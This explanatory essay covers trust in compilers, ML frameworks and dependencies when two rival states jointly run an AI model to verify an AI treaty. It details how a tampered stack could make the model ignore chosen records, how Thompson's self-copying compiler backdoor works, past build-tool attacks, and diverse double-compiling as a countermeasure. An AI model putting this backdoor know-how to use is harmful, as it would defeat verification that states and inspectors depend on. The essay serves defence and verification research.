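# Trust in compilers, machine-learning frameworks and software dependencies between rival states

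## The software beneath a jointly governed model

Trust in the software stack is a problem for both computer security and arms control. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. To answer a question with those weights, a computer also needs a software stack, which consists of a framework, libraries, compilers, a driver, firmware and an operating system. Anyone who can alter one of these parts can change the model's answers without changing the weights. Most users deal with this risk by trusting their suppliers, but two rival states that want to run a model together have no supplier they both trust.

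The problem comes up in research on how states could check each other's compliance with agreements on AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, verified by both sides, where programs examine secret data and release only the results the two sides agreed on. They concede that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one. If one is built, the two sides will have to agree on its software and on every later change to that software.

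### States A and B

Suppose that states A and B have signed a treaty limiting large AI training runs. Each hands over confidential electricity logs, inspection notes and lists of its data centres. One AI model reads these records in a shared facility on neutral ground, with staff from both states present, and marks the entries that human inspectors should look into. Both states tested the model before they accepted it. Its weights are now fixed, each side keeps a copy of them, and neither may change the model or anything beneath it without the other's agreement. A company in state A supplies both the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic and the software that drives them. B has excellent programmers but makes no comparable chips.

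State A would gain if the model overlooked one of A's undeclared data centres or flagged B's honest records as suspicious, or if B's records leaked from the facility. State B has the same incentives in reverse.

### The layers

Programmers write and review source code, which is text that processors cannot run. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. Nearly every program also has dependencies, other software that it needs in order to be built or to run, and those have dependencies of their own. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone planted and can set off with a chosen input, the trigger. A backdoor that exists only in the binary can go unnoticed no matter how many people carefully review the source code.

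From the model downwards, the facility's stack looks roughly like this:

| Layer | What it does | Who typically makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Loads the weights and lays out the model's computation as a series of operations | Large AI companies with outside contributors: PyTorch began at Meta, JAX at Google |
| Math and communication libraries | Carry out the heavy operations, above all matrix multiplication, and move data between GPUs | Mostly the GPU maker, for example NVIDIA |
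| Machine-learning compiler | Turns the model's computation into fast code for a particular chip | Open-source projects with company backing, such as XLA and TVM, or the framework's own developers |
| GPU driver | Lets the operating system send commands to the GPU and manage its memory | The GPU maker |
| Firmware | Runs on small controllers inside the GPU and other components, and starts them up | The makers of the chips and circuit boards |
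| Operating system | Starts programs, reads files, shares out memory and keeps programs apart | For Linux, thousands of contributors, with firms such as Red Hat packaging the result |
| Build tools | Compilers, package managers and build servers that produce the binaries of all the other layers | Open-source projects such as GCC and LLVM; each supplier runs its own build servers |

Every other binary in the table passes through the build tools, and a compiler can carry a backdoor that copies itself into later compilers. These tools are easy to forget because they finish running before the model starts.

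*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that AI operators use in production. These projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. Tracing their direct and indirect dependencies led to 11,508 packages and a total of about 392 million lines, or nearly four lines of dependencies for each line in the original projects. A and B would need only part of this stack, since it covers data collection and training as well as running a model. However, the count leaves out GPU drivers, and for projects in C and C++ it includes only direct dependencies.

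Some of this software could be made smaller. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operating system for one narrow job can omit many drivers and the whole graphical interface. It also notes that some hypervisors, the programs that keep several operating systems apart on one machine, have only tens of thousands of lines of code. Two governments could plausibly read that much. The framework, the math libraries and the GPU driver are harder to cut down because the model's speed depends on them.

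### What a matching hash shows

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file by a fixed formula. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. So A and B can each compute the hash of the weights, and if it matches the value written into the treaty, they can be confident that the file is the one they approved.

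That confidence covers the file and nothing else. Write the model's answer as

y = S(W, x)

where W is the weights, x is the record under examination and S is all the software in the table. The hash pins down W. Now suppose A gets a modified stack S′ into the facility. It computes exactly what S computes, except when a record contains a certain odd string of digits in a serial number, and then it returns "no discrepancy". The weights have not changed, so their hash still matches. Every test record gives the right answer too, unless a tester happens to include the string.

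The hash also fails to detect accidental changes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the engine that serves a model translates its operations into routines for the particular hardware, and the choice of routine can alter the numerical results while the weights stay the same. A driver update that changes how one of those routines handles decimals can also alter the results.

Another problem is that software computes the hash, so a dishonest operating system could display the expected fingerprint and load a different file. B can take a copy of the weights home and hash it on a machine it trusts, but B still does not know what is in the GPU's memory when the model runs. More generally, Harack and colleagues say that the credibility of a digital claim typically depends on trust in every layer beneath it. The main exception they allow is a class of cryptographic proofs that a sceptic can check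 without knowing anything about the machine that produced them.

A and B should also hash every binary in the stack. Matching hashes would show that the facility runs the same binaries that both sides hold on file, but not that those binaries do what their source code describes, which is much harder to establish. Signatures from the supplier give only limited help. In early 2026, attackers got into the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a widely used AI library, through a compromised dependency and published a release that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus use the case to show how malicious code can carry valid signatures when the legitimate build system produced it.

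### Freeze the stack or patch it

The states could agree on one set of binaries, hash them all and never change them. This would keep the model's behaviour as stable as software can keep it, but it would also leave every security flaw in those binaries open for as long as the treaty lasts. In 2026, people are finding such flaws faster than ever before.

CVEs are entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the tracker CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck had already passed 100,000 the day before, and its researcher Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to searches with AI. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in a single monthly release in July (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports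 that on 30 September NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU display driver, one of the layers closest to the model. Of these, 63 were of high severity, and the affected parts included the firmware and the part of the driver that runs with the operating system's full privileges.

These totals overstate the danger to any one machine. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of catalogued flaws, a share that has held steady, and ordinary criminals cannot reach a facility with no internet connection. But for A and B, the likely attacker is the other party to the treaty, which has an exact copy of the stack, can search it with AI tools for as long as it likes, and regularly submits files that the facility's software has to open. A carefully malformed electricity log would be enough to exploit a flaw in the code that reads it.

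Slow patching is dangerous too. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reported that Google has found an AI tool that analyses security patches and generates attacks from them, so releasing a fix can help attackers target everyone who has not yet installed it. Sometimes attackers can find the flaw without the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an undisclosed flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public patch came out. Two governments that take three months to review a driver would be exposed for those months. Since each has a veto, a state that already knows how to exploit the old version has a reason to delay the review.

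Updating quickly has its own risks, because each new binary may change what the model does and is another opportunity to plant malicious code. A state that has hidden a backdoor in an update will want its partner to install it quickly, and a real security emergency is the best excuse for rushing. Haste also causes accidents. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency and others in November 2026, Hendrix and Faler raised the possibility that the rush to patch was causing failures, though several failures in one week are weak evidence of a common cause.

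Accepting only security fixes would partly solve the problem. NVIDIA already does something similar for retired GPUs. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) describes a security-only driver for three old chip generations, with further updates planned through 2028. Smaller updates leave less to review and are less likely to change the model's answers. However, B would still receive a new binary from a company in state A and rely on that company's word for what it contains.

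### An attacker who wants to stay hidden

The amount of checking needed depends on the attacker it has to stop. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on arms-control-style agreements between rival states, starts from the hardest case, in which each side is a government colluding with all of its domestic companies and has the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. In the draft, one side operates the hardware and the other inspects it. A and B each do both, so either may be the attacker, and a sound procedure has to protect each from the other.

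Under that assumption, the draft treats foreign-made chips as untrusted even after inspection, along with any foreign software that lacks a mathematical proof of correctness. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey that found no single checking technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Software is a risk because many people handle it, and a government might direct any of them.

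States in a treaty are usually more careful than an attacker who will try anything regardless of the consequences, because they want to keep the treaty or at least appear to obey it. This matters because nobody can defend 100 million lines of code against that kind of attacker. Aumann and Lindell (2010) formally defined the more careful behaviour in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had mostly designed either for opponents who follow the rules but snoop or for opponents who may do anything. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, and they listed political and diplomatic settings among those where it is found.

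Their definition uses a number ε between 0 and 1, called the deterrence factor. If a strategy can succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must detect the cheating with probability at least ε·p. Cheating can still succeed, but it carries a known risk of detection. Tolerating some chance of successful cheating makes protection much more efficient. In their two-party protocol, one side prepares several scrambled copies of a program, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check that they were built correctly. Three copies are enough for ε = 1/2, and ten bring it to about 9/10, provided a second parameter of the protocol increases along with the number of copies.

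Whether a given ε deters anyone depends on the stakes. In the formulation that the working draft takes from Aumann and Lindell, cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

If A and B's reviewers would catch a planted change one time in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times what the cheater hopes to gain in order to deter it. A state that is about to leave the treaty, or that expects a decisive advantage from one undetected violation, may not be deterred even then. Aumann and Lindell could prove the probability of detection, ε, for their protocols, but for a team of engineers reading a driver update it can only be guessed. The attacker may be able to estimate it more accurately than the reviewers, because it can rehearse on a replica of the facility until an attack works reliably.

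It is harder to tell whether a detected anomaly is cheating. In one version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, detection produces a message that names the cheater, but there is no such message in a data centre. According to the working draft, a hash mismatch may come from an attempt at evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. The deterrent weakens if A can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, and false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if B treats every malfunction as a violation. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand for its typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on investigative steps that end in a finding of either error or malice, but it does not specify those steps.

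For A and B this lowers the odds in the formula. Suppose that reviewers notice half of all planted changes, but can show that only one in five of those they notice was deliberate. The relevant probability is then one in ten. Suppose also that the model flags an electricity log from state A one week and passes it the next, after a driver update. A's engineers blame rounding in a new math routine. They may well be right, but an attacker would have chosen a change that could be explained this way.

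## A compiler that hides its own backdoor

State B can respond to a suspicious update by asking for the source code, reading it and compiling it at home, but this might not help. The US Air Force had a similar plan in the early 1970s, when it wanted to keep secret and top-secret files together on Pentagon computers running Honeywell's Multics operating system. Its contract required Honeywell to deliver the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system itself. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, tested Multics by attacking it and warned in 1974 that recompiling might not be enough. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their report with a commentary.

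A backdoor that exists only in a program's binary usually disappears when someone recompiles the program from clean source. But Honeywell's PL/I compiler was itself written in PL/I, so it could compile itself. An attacker could alter the compiler's binary so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled certain parts of the operating system, and added the same alteration whenever it compiled its own source. The backdoor would then survive even if everything were recompiled. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, which together took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. They wrote that even several hundred times as much would be nominal to a foreign agent.

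They did not build the compiler backdoor, but they planted a simpler, harmless one in MIT's copy of Multics, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Their report hinted that it was there, but nobody found it until about a year later, when an audit at General Motors turned up an odd error code.

### Thompson's three steps

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built what Karger and Schell had described. He explained it in his lecture for the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, starts with a puzzle from his college days, which is to write a program that prints its own source code. The program can't simply contain a full copy of its text, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. The way out is to store the text once, with a gap in it, and fill the gap with the stored text. Russ Cox, one of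 the developers of the Go programming language, gives a one-line example in Python on his blog, in research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023):

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The part in quotation marks is the stored text, and `%r` marks the gap. The last instruction prints the stored text with a quoted copy of itself in the gap and turns `%%` into a single `%`, which gives exactly the line above. Such a program can contain any amount of other code and will print that code too.

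In his second step, Thompson shows how a compiler can "learn" a fact. Programmers write `\n` for the start of a new line, and a compiler must convert those two characters to the number 10. The C compiler is written in C, so its source can define `\n` as `\n`. This circular definition works if the compiler that compiles it already has the number. The first time, a programmer has to write 10 in the source, compile it and install the resulting binary. After that, the programmer can replace the 10 with `\n`, and each compiler binary will pass the number on to the next even though it no longer appears in the source.

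The third step replaces the number with a backdoor. Thompson made two additions to the compiler's source. One checked whether the compiler was compiling `login`, the Unix program that asks for a password, and if so made `login` accept a second password that Thompson had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed that. So the other addition checked whether the compiler was compiling itself, and if so inserted both additions into the new binary, using the trick of the self-printing program. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the binary and deleted the additions from the source. Security researchers call this a trusting-trust attack, after the title of the lecture.

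### The code from 1975

At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had asked for it. Cox saw the recording, asked Thompson for the code, and published it with a line-by-line commentary. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, both last modified in June 1975. The script only converts the program's text into the list of bytes that the self-printing step needs.

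After the compiler reads each line of source code, the backdoor compares it with four fixed strings. One is `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, the line in `login` that scrambles the password a user has typed. After this line, the backdoor adds a few instructions that accept the password "codenih" for any existing account. The other three strings come from the compiler's own source. A line such as `while(getline()) {` could occur in many programs, so the backdoor acts on it only after finding a more distinctive line, and it inserts its own text only after finding all three in order. It also switches itself off when a programmer tells the compiler to display the text it has read, because the additions would be visible.

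Cox ran all this in a simulator of the Unix of that period. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the subverted one was 12,918. He then used the subverted compiler to compile the compiler's clean source, and the resulting binary was also 12,918 bytes. It differed from the subverted compiler in six bytes, because each binary contains the name of its source file. Compiling the clean source again with the new binary produced an identical copy. He installed the result, rebuilt both the compiler and `login` from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the backdoor password "codenih".

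Many projects, including the widely used compiler GCC, test a compiler by having it compile itself repeatedly until the output stops changing. Wheeler (2009) points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a subverted compiler can pass this test. The one that Cox ran did pass. B could read every line of a compiler's source, rebuild it with the compiler A had supplied, get an exact copy of A's binary, and wrongly conclude that A was honest.

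### A byte too many

Thompson tried the attack on colleagues at Bell Labs. McIlroy (2021) writes in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, an email thread among Unix veterans, that someone in a group called PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research department's machine and took it. Thompson has said he arranged for somebody to steal it. The group's `login` program eventually acquired the backdoor as well.

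In the same thread, Thompson (2021) recalled that the compiler then began to grow by one byte each time the group recompiled it. A compiler rebuilt from unchanged source should settle at a fixed size, so steady growth means that something in the binary is adding to itself. The cause was a bug of Thompson's that added an extra zero byte to a piece of stored text on each round. The group experimented until they broke the self-copying part, and Thompson was not sure that they ever understood what they had found. Linderman (2021) remembers it a little differently, saying that a colleague listed the names of the subroutines in the binary and found one that was not in the source. Both accounts are recollections from more than forty years later, and both may be right.

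Neither clue would help much against a careful attacker. The version that Cox published doesn't have the bug, and an attacker can remove telltale names from a binary. Wheeler wrote in 2009 that nobody had detected Thompson's attack. He corrects this in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and warns against expecting the next attacker to make the same mistake, which is easy to test for.

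### Triggers, payloads and fragility

Wheeler's dissertation divides the attack into triggers, the conditions under which the compiler does something malicious, and payloads, the code that does it. The attacker needs at least two triggers, one for the program it wants to subvert and one for the compiler. At A and B's facility, A would do better to target the part of the framework that returns the model's answers, or the program that computes the hash of the weights, than to target `login`.

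Wheeler uses "fragility" for the ways a trigger can fail. It may fire on the wrong program and expose the attack. It may also fail to fire, and if the compiler fails to recognise its own source even once, the next compiler is clean and the attack ends. Thompson's code was fragile in this second way. It doesn't work on the version of Unix released in June 1974, because the backdoor sits in the compiler's preprocessor, which in that version ignored files that did not begin with a `#` sign, including the compiler's own source file. A programmer who rewrote any of the three lines the backdoor looked for would also have disabled it without knowing.

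Routine updates to the compiler can break a backdoor in it, but Wheeler thinks this fragility helps B less than it seems to. An attacker can include many narrow triggers so that some survive each change, and can use a working backdoor to get back in and replace the ones that failed. A payload that misfires looks like an ordinary compiler bug, which programmers tend to work around. The triggers can also be outside the compiler, in the assembler, the loader or the operating system. If A's engineers help develop the compiler, they also know which parts of the source are about to change. A programmer who posts online as harrysintonen has built a backdoor for GCC that inserts itself into any new version of the compiler. Most of the effort, about two hours, went into a general tool for making the self-printing part.

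Reading the source can't expose any of this because the source is clean, and testing is unlikely to expose it either. The backdoor that Karger and Schell put into Multics opened only for a particular 72-bit key, so a tester trying random keys would have about one chance in 5 × 10²¹ of hitting it on each attempt.

That leaves the binary, which contains the malicious instructions. Wheeler judged in 2009 that repeated, thorough review of an industrial compiler's binary was impractical. AI tools may have made it more practical, but the programs B uses to inspect binaries were also produced by a compiler. B also can't just compile the same source with another compiler and compare the results, because two uncompromised compilers normally produce different binaries. Diverse double-compiling, the technique in Wheeler's title, gets around this by compiling twice.

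### Attacks on build tools in the wild

Criminals and spies have attacked build tools several times since, mostly by cruder means.

Induc, a virus that antivirus firms began to detect in August 2009, came closest to Thompson's design. It spread through Delphi, a Windows programming environment that compiles source code into intermediate files and links these into a program. According to Kaspersky Lab, when someone ran an infected program, the virus looked for a suitable version of Delphi on the machine. If it found one, it compiled a doctored copy of one standard library file. Securelist's *A short history of Induc* adds that it then deleted the doctored source. Every program later built on that machine contained the virus and could spread it to other programmers' machines.

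Induc therefore reproduced itself through compilation, but not in the way Thompson's backdoor did. Wheeler's dissertation describes the virus as modifying the compiler itself. *Win32/Induc.C* (Lipovský, 2011) more exactly describes it as altering a library that Delphi adds to every program. Recompiling that one file from clean source would have cleaned the library, whereas recompiling Thompson's compiler from clean source left the backdoor in place.

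Even so, it went unnoticed for about a year. According to Securelist, the first version did nothing except spread, so antivirus software had no suspicious behaviour to detect. The virus got into popular programs and into Trojans for stealing bank details, whose makers' own computers had evidently been infected. One of the popular programs, the messenger QIP, checked its own checksum when it started. The virus had entered during compilation, before anyone computed the checksum, so the infected version passed the check, and QIP malfunctioned when antivirus software removed the virus. The hashes that A and B keep on file would have the same weakness if the compiler was already subverted when they made the binaries. A 2011 variant added a payload that downloaded other malware, including a program for stealing passwords.

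XcodeGhost, in 2015, did not reproduce itself. *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, a report by the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes how the malware's makers added a malicious file to installers for Xcode, Apple's software for building apps, and put these on the Chinese company Baidu's file-sharing service. According to a blog post by the firm, which SecurityWeek quoted, the file sat in a folder that Xcode searches by default, so its code went into every iPhone app that a developer built with that copy. An infected app could not alter anyone else's Xcode, so each new case began with another developer downloading a doctored installer. The malware still reached a great many people. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* counted more than 39 infected apps, including WeChat, and Wheeler's page cites an estimate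 of over 4,000 by another firm, FireEye.

The SUNSPOT malware put a backdoor into Orion while the American software company SolarWinds was building the product. Nobody has reported that SUNSPOT copied itself through a compiler. Wheeler classes the case as a subverted build process and recommends that other people rebuild such software independently and compare the results. This would catch malware confined to the supplier's own build machines, but not a backdoor in a compiler that all the rebuilders had downloaded from the same place.

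Wheeler's page also repeats one account, supported only by the word of a programmer, Mike Stute, of Thompson's full attack being used maliciously. Stute recalled spending days on a program that kept altering its own source before he realised that a former graduate student had tampered with the compiler. Recompiling the compiler didn't help, because it reinfected itself. The compiler also put a secret password into `login`.

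### Whether anyone needs Thompson's method

Cox concludes on research!rsc that "No one needs Ken's backdoor", because there are far easier ways to attack a software supply chain. Securelist said much the same of Induc in 2009. The record seems to support them, since XcodeGhost reached WeChat through a doctored installer on a file-sharing site. But the record is biased because it contains only the attacks that somebody found, and Thompson designed his to avoid detection.

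The easy ways are easy because, as Cox says, almost nobody checks that the binaries they run match the source, and few people read the source. Wheeler notes that each of the attacker's alternatives has a known method of detection. Customers can detect a swapped binary by recompiling the source and comparing the results, and they can look for hidden code by reading the source. Few customers do either, so few attackers need a method that is harder to detect. But two rival states would make these checks, and the Pentagon's contract for Multics shows that this situation is hardly new. Karger and Schell thought of the compiler backdoor because they were asking what a foreign agent could still do to a customer who had the source and recompiled it.

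Even if B reads and rebuilds everything it can, A still has ways to attack. B will catch a binary that doesn't match its source, but its reviewers may miss a flaw disguised as a mistake in the source, as nearly everyone missed the backdoor in the xz compression tools. B also can't read or rebuild a GPU driver that comes without source code. While A can attack through such a driver, Cox is right even about A and B, because A has no reason to go to the trouble of subverting a compiler. But if the treaty obliges A's chip company to show B the driver's source, the compiler that turns this source into a binary becomes a much more attractive target. If A and B both use the same backdoored copy of that compiler, their separate rebuilds will match and both will contain the backdoor.

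The attack carries an unusual risk for a state that wants to appear to keep the treaty. A can explain away a rounding error or a missing check on a file's length as carelessness, but nobody accidentally writes code that recognises a compiler's source and copies itself into the result. If B found such code, it would be clear that someone had planted it deliberately. The two states might still dispute who did it, since people in many countries write and package a compiler like GCC, and Wheeler observes that the culprit becomes harder to identify the longer an attack goes unnoticed. While source review is B's only check, A may reasonably expect B never to find the attack. If B had a test that reliably caught subverted compilers, this would be one of the worst ways for A to cheat.

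## Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) uses a second compiler to test whether a compiler's binary matches its source code. The tester doesn't need to know what a backdoor would look like or what would trigger it. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a 1998 online post of a few sentences. Wheeler developed and named it, published a first trial in 2005 and added a formal proof in his 2009 dissertation.

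A trusting-trust attack persists because a subverted compiler binary compiles each later version of the compiler and can insert its malicious code again. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) compiles the compiler's source code with a different compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and checks whether the final binary matches the original.

### The procedure

Write compile(s, C) for the binary that compiler C produces from source code s. The test uses five things:

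- X, the binary of the compiler under test
- sX, the source code that supposedly matches X
- P, the parent, which is the compiler binary that supposedly turned sX into X
- sP, the parent's source code, often an older version of sX
- T, the trusted compiler, a binary from somewhere else

The tester takes four steps:

1. Repeat the build that supposedly produced X, and check that it gives X again (the regeneration check).
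2. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: stage1 = compile(sP, T).
3. Use the result to compile the source of the compiler under test: stage2 = compile(sX, stage1).
4. Compare stage2 with X, bit for bit.

Wheeler likens the regeneration check to the control in an experiment. A subverted compiler can pass it, as Thompson's did, so passing is not evidence that a compiler is clean. A failure usually means that the tester lacks some detail of the original build, such as a compiler option, and that step 4 would fail for the same reason.

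Suppliers often release a compiler that has compiled its own source. Then sP and sX are the same, the regeneration check only tests whether compile(sX, X) produces X, and reviewers read one body of source instead of two.

DDC compiles twice because two compilers almost never turn the same source into the same binary, and T may even generate code for a different type of processor. Many people think DDC assumes that two compilers will produce the same binary from the same source, a mistake Wheeler has been correcting since his first paper. His example is a C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two sound compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. A compiler is a program too, and its output is a binary. P and stage1 are different binaries made from the same source, so they should give the same output when each compiles sX.

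### A clean compiler and a subverted one

Suppose state A gives state B a C compiler and its source code, s, and says that the compiler compiled itself. Then sX and sP are both s. B also has an unrelated compiler, T. Let K be the binary that a build without tampering produces, and K′ the same compiler with a backdoor like Thompson's.

| Step | A supplied K (clean) | A supplied K′ (subverted) |
|---|---|---|
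| Regeneration check: compile s with the supplied binary | K, a match | K′, also a match |
| Stage 1: compile s with T | M, a different binary | M, the same as on the left |
| Stage 2: compile s with M | K | K |
| Compare stage 2 with the supplied binary | Match | No match |

M does the same job as K but may run more slowly because T chose its machine instructions. Stages 1 and 2 give the same results in both columns because they don't use the binary from A. In the right-hand column, B learns that K′ contains something that s doesn't account for. For the version of Thompson's compiler that Cox ran, this would have been about 2,200 extra bytes.

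The outcome changes if T has a backdoor that acts on s. If that backdoor differs from A's, stage 2 will match neither K nor K′, and B will at least know that something is wrong. But if T contains A's backdoor, M will contain it too, stage 2 will be K′, and B will see a match.

### What the proof establishes

Wheeler's dissertation contains three formal proofs, which an automated theorem prover found and a separate program checked. The main proof concludes that if stage2 equals X, then X exactly corresponds to sX. This means that X does nothing more, less or different from what the source specifies. The argument is short:

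1. Assume that T accurately translates sP.
2. Assume that an accurate translation of sP is a compiler that accurately translates sX. Stage1 is then such a compiler.
3. Stage2 is stage1's translation of sX, so stage2 exactly corresponds to sX.
4. If X is identical to stage2, then X exactly corresponds to sX as well.

This would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed the test, so another proof shows that under normal conditions stage2 always equals X. It needs nine assumptions, compared with five for the main proof. The additional assumptions include that P matches sP, that P compiled sX into X, and that sP describes a compiler that is deterministic and portable when it compiles sX. The remaining proof shows that P matches sP, assuming that any compiler used to produce P was accurate.

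A deterministic compiler always gives the same output for the same input. A portable one doesn't rely on anything the programming language leaves open. Wheeler illustrates this with a C program that adds one to a number. The program must print 6 when given 5, whichever compiler built it, but its output for 2,147,483,648 may depend on the compiler, because the C standard only guarantees room for 16-bit integers.

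A match is therefore much more informative than a mismatch. If T and the machines are sound, a match shows that the binary and source correspond. A mismatch shows only that at least one of the nine assumptions is false, but not which one. For example, X could be a faithful binary with some unused bytes at the end.

The test does not prove that T is sound. Wheeler uses "trusted" narrowly, to mean that the tester has good reason to believe that nothing hidden in T affects this particular compilation. T can still be full of bugs, and even of backdoors aimed at other programs. The tester needs the same narrow trust in the machines, the program that compares the files, and the way they obtained X. Wheeler says that passing the test is closer to legal proof than to mathematical proof, and that further runs with other compilers strengthen the evidence.

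### Wheeler's four demonstrations

Wheeler first tried DDC on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as T. GCC had also built the first tcc binary in the chain, so this trial showed that the procedure could work but did little to test it with an independent compiler. Although tcc passed the regeneration check, stage 2 did not match. After much effort, he found two causes, neither malicious. One was a bug in how tcc handled small negative numbers, which made a self-compiled tcc use six-byte instructions where a tcc compiled by GCC used three-byte ones with the same effect. The other was that tcc stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes and never set the last two, so these held whatever was already in memory. After he patched both, the files were identical.

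Wheeler then tested two small Lisp compilers from earlier research by Goerigk, who had written one correctly and given the other a backdoor of Thompson's kind. Wheeler used GNU Clisp as the trusted compiler, so he first had to port both compilers from a theorem prover's language to Common Lisp. Both could regenerate themselves, and both compiled a factorial function into the same code. But when they compiled a one-line login program that returned "This is the CORRECT login", the altered compiler changed "CORRECT" to "INCORRECT". Stage 2 matched the correct compiler but not the altered one. When Wheeler listed the differences, he immediately saw that they involved the login program. The altered compiler was the only malicious one of the four he tested, and he knew beforehand that it was malicious.

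GCC was the hardest case. Wheeler and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, first tried to reproduce the GCC binary shipped with Fedora Linux. They failed, even with help from an engineer at Red Hat, because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built the compiler. Wheeler therefore made his own test binary from the source of GCC 3.0.4, using Fedora's GCC to start the process. T was version 11.0 of Intel's C++ compiler, which also compiles C. He chose such an old GCC partly because Intel's compiler gave error messages when compiling three newer versions.

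The binaries still differed at first. The build had written the name of a working directory into the compiler, so both runs had to use the same name. It also used an outdated form of a standard Unix command. The cause that took longest to find was in GCC's build instructions, which were supposed to recompile everything at each stage but skipped a library called libiberty. The resulting binary therefore mixed code from two compilers. Once Wheeler forced the build to recompile the library, DDC gave a binary identical to the one under test. His check covered only the C compiler, not the assembler, linker, standard C library or operating system.

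Every unexpected mismatch in these trials had an innocent cause. A and B should expect innocent mismatches the first time they try, and a state that has planted a backdoor could exploit this by blaming the mismatch it causes on something like directory names for months. They can rule out many innocent explanations by recording every detail of the build and passing the regeneration check first, but the tcc trial shows that some will remain.

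### GNU Mes

As far as Wheeler knows, nobody else had publicly used DDC on a real binary until 2019, when developers applied it to GNU Mes, a small Scheme interpreter and C compiler. The Guix operating system builds the rest of its software from Mes, so a backdoor in Mes could spread to all of it. According to Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019), developers from Guix, Nix and Debian each compiled Mes with a different major version of GCC, then used the result to compile Mes again. All three got bit-for-bit identical binaries. Later work produced the same binary starting from tcc.

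Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence. The three teams had used versions of the same compiler, GCC, on systems that all had the Linux kernel and the same standard C library. A backdoor put into GCC before those versions diverged could have been in all three. The run with tcc was a better check, although Wheeler found the published details sketchy.

Wheeler's page describes a 2018 University of Oslo thesis for which Yrjan Skrimstad built a trusting-trust attack in the Go language and then used three starting compilers to detect it.

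### What can pass the test

DDC compares a binary with its source, so it will pass a compiler whose source is malicious. Wheeler mentions a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled, which users discovered in 2016. DDC would typically not detect this. It also won't detect an ordinary bug in the compiler's source, which an attacker can exploit. Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr demonstrated this in 2015 with innocent-looking code for `sudo`, a program that gives Unix users administrator rights.

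Reviewers also have to read the parent's source. Suppose A's engineers slip a self-copying backdoor into the source of version 2 of a compiler and remove it from the source of version 3. If the binary of version 2 compiles version 3, the binary of version 3 will contain the backdoor even though its source is clean. DDC on version 3 will still give a match, because stage 1 is built from the source of version 2 and so contains the backdoor too. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack. His remedies are to examine every change to the source and run DDC on each release before anyone compiles with it.

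An attacker who can't avoid the test may try to subvert T. The backdoor in T must then have exactly the same effect as the one in X, since any difference would show up in stage 2. This is easiest if T and X share code, or if some version of X once compiled T. In his dissertation, Wheeler suggests several ways to make it harder:

- Use a compiler that different people wrote from scratch.
- Use one that is older than X, from original disks that nobody has been able to tamper with. Its authors could hardly have planted a trigger for a compiler that did not yet exist.
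- Run the test on a different processor and operating system.
- Rename variables and reorder statements in the source first, so that a trigger fails to recognise it.

A compromised operating system could also show the tester a clean file while running a subverted one, so Wheeler advises shutting the machine down and reading the file directly from its storage.

Hardware is a much bigger problem. A subverted chip could interfere with the design of later chips. DDC applies to chips in principle, but step 4 requires a way to tell whether two chips are equal. Even chips that haven't been subverted differ in small defects, so a strict comparison would raise false alarms. A result for one chip also doesn't apply to the next chip from the same factory. Chip designers often don't know what should be on the chip, because suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks keep the details secret. Wheeler's page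 mentions an X-ray method, reported in 2019, that may one day image an entire chip without damaging it.

### Programs that share mistakes

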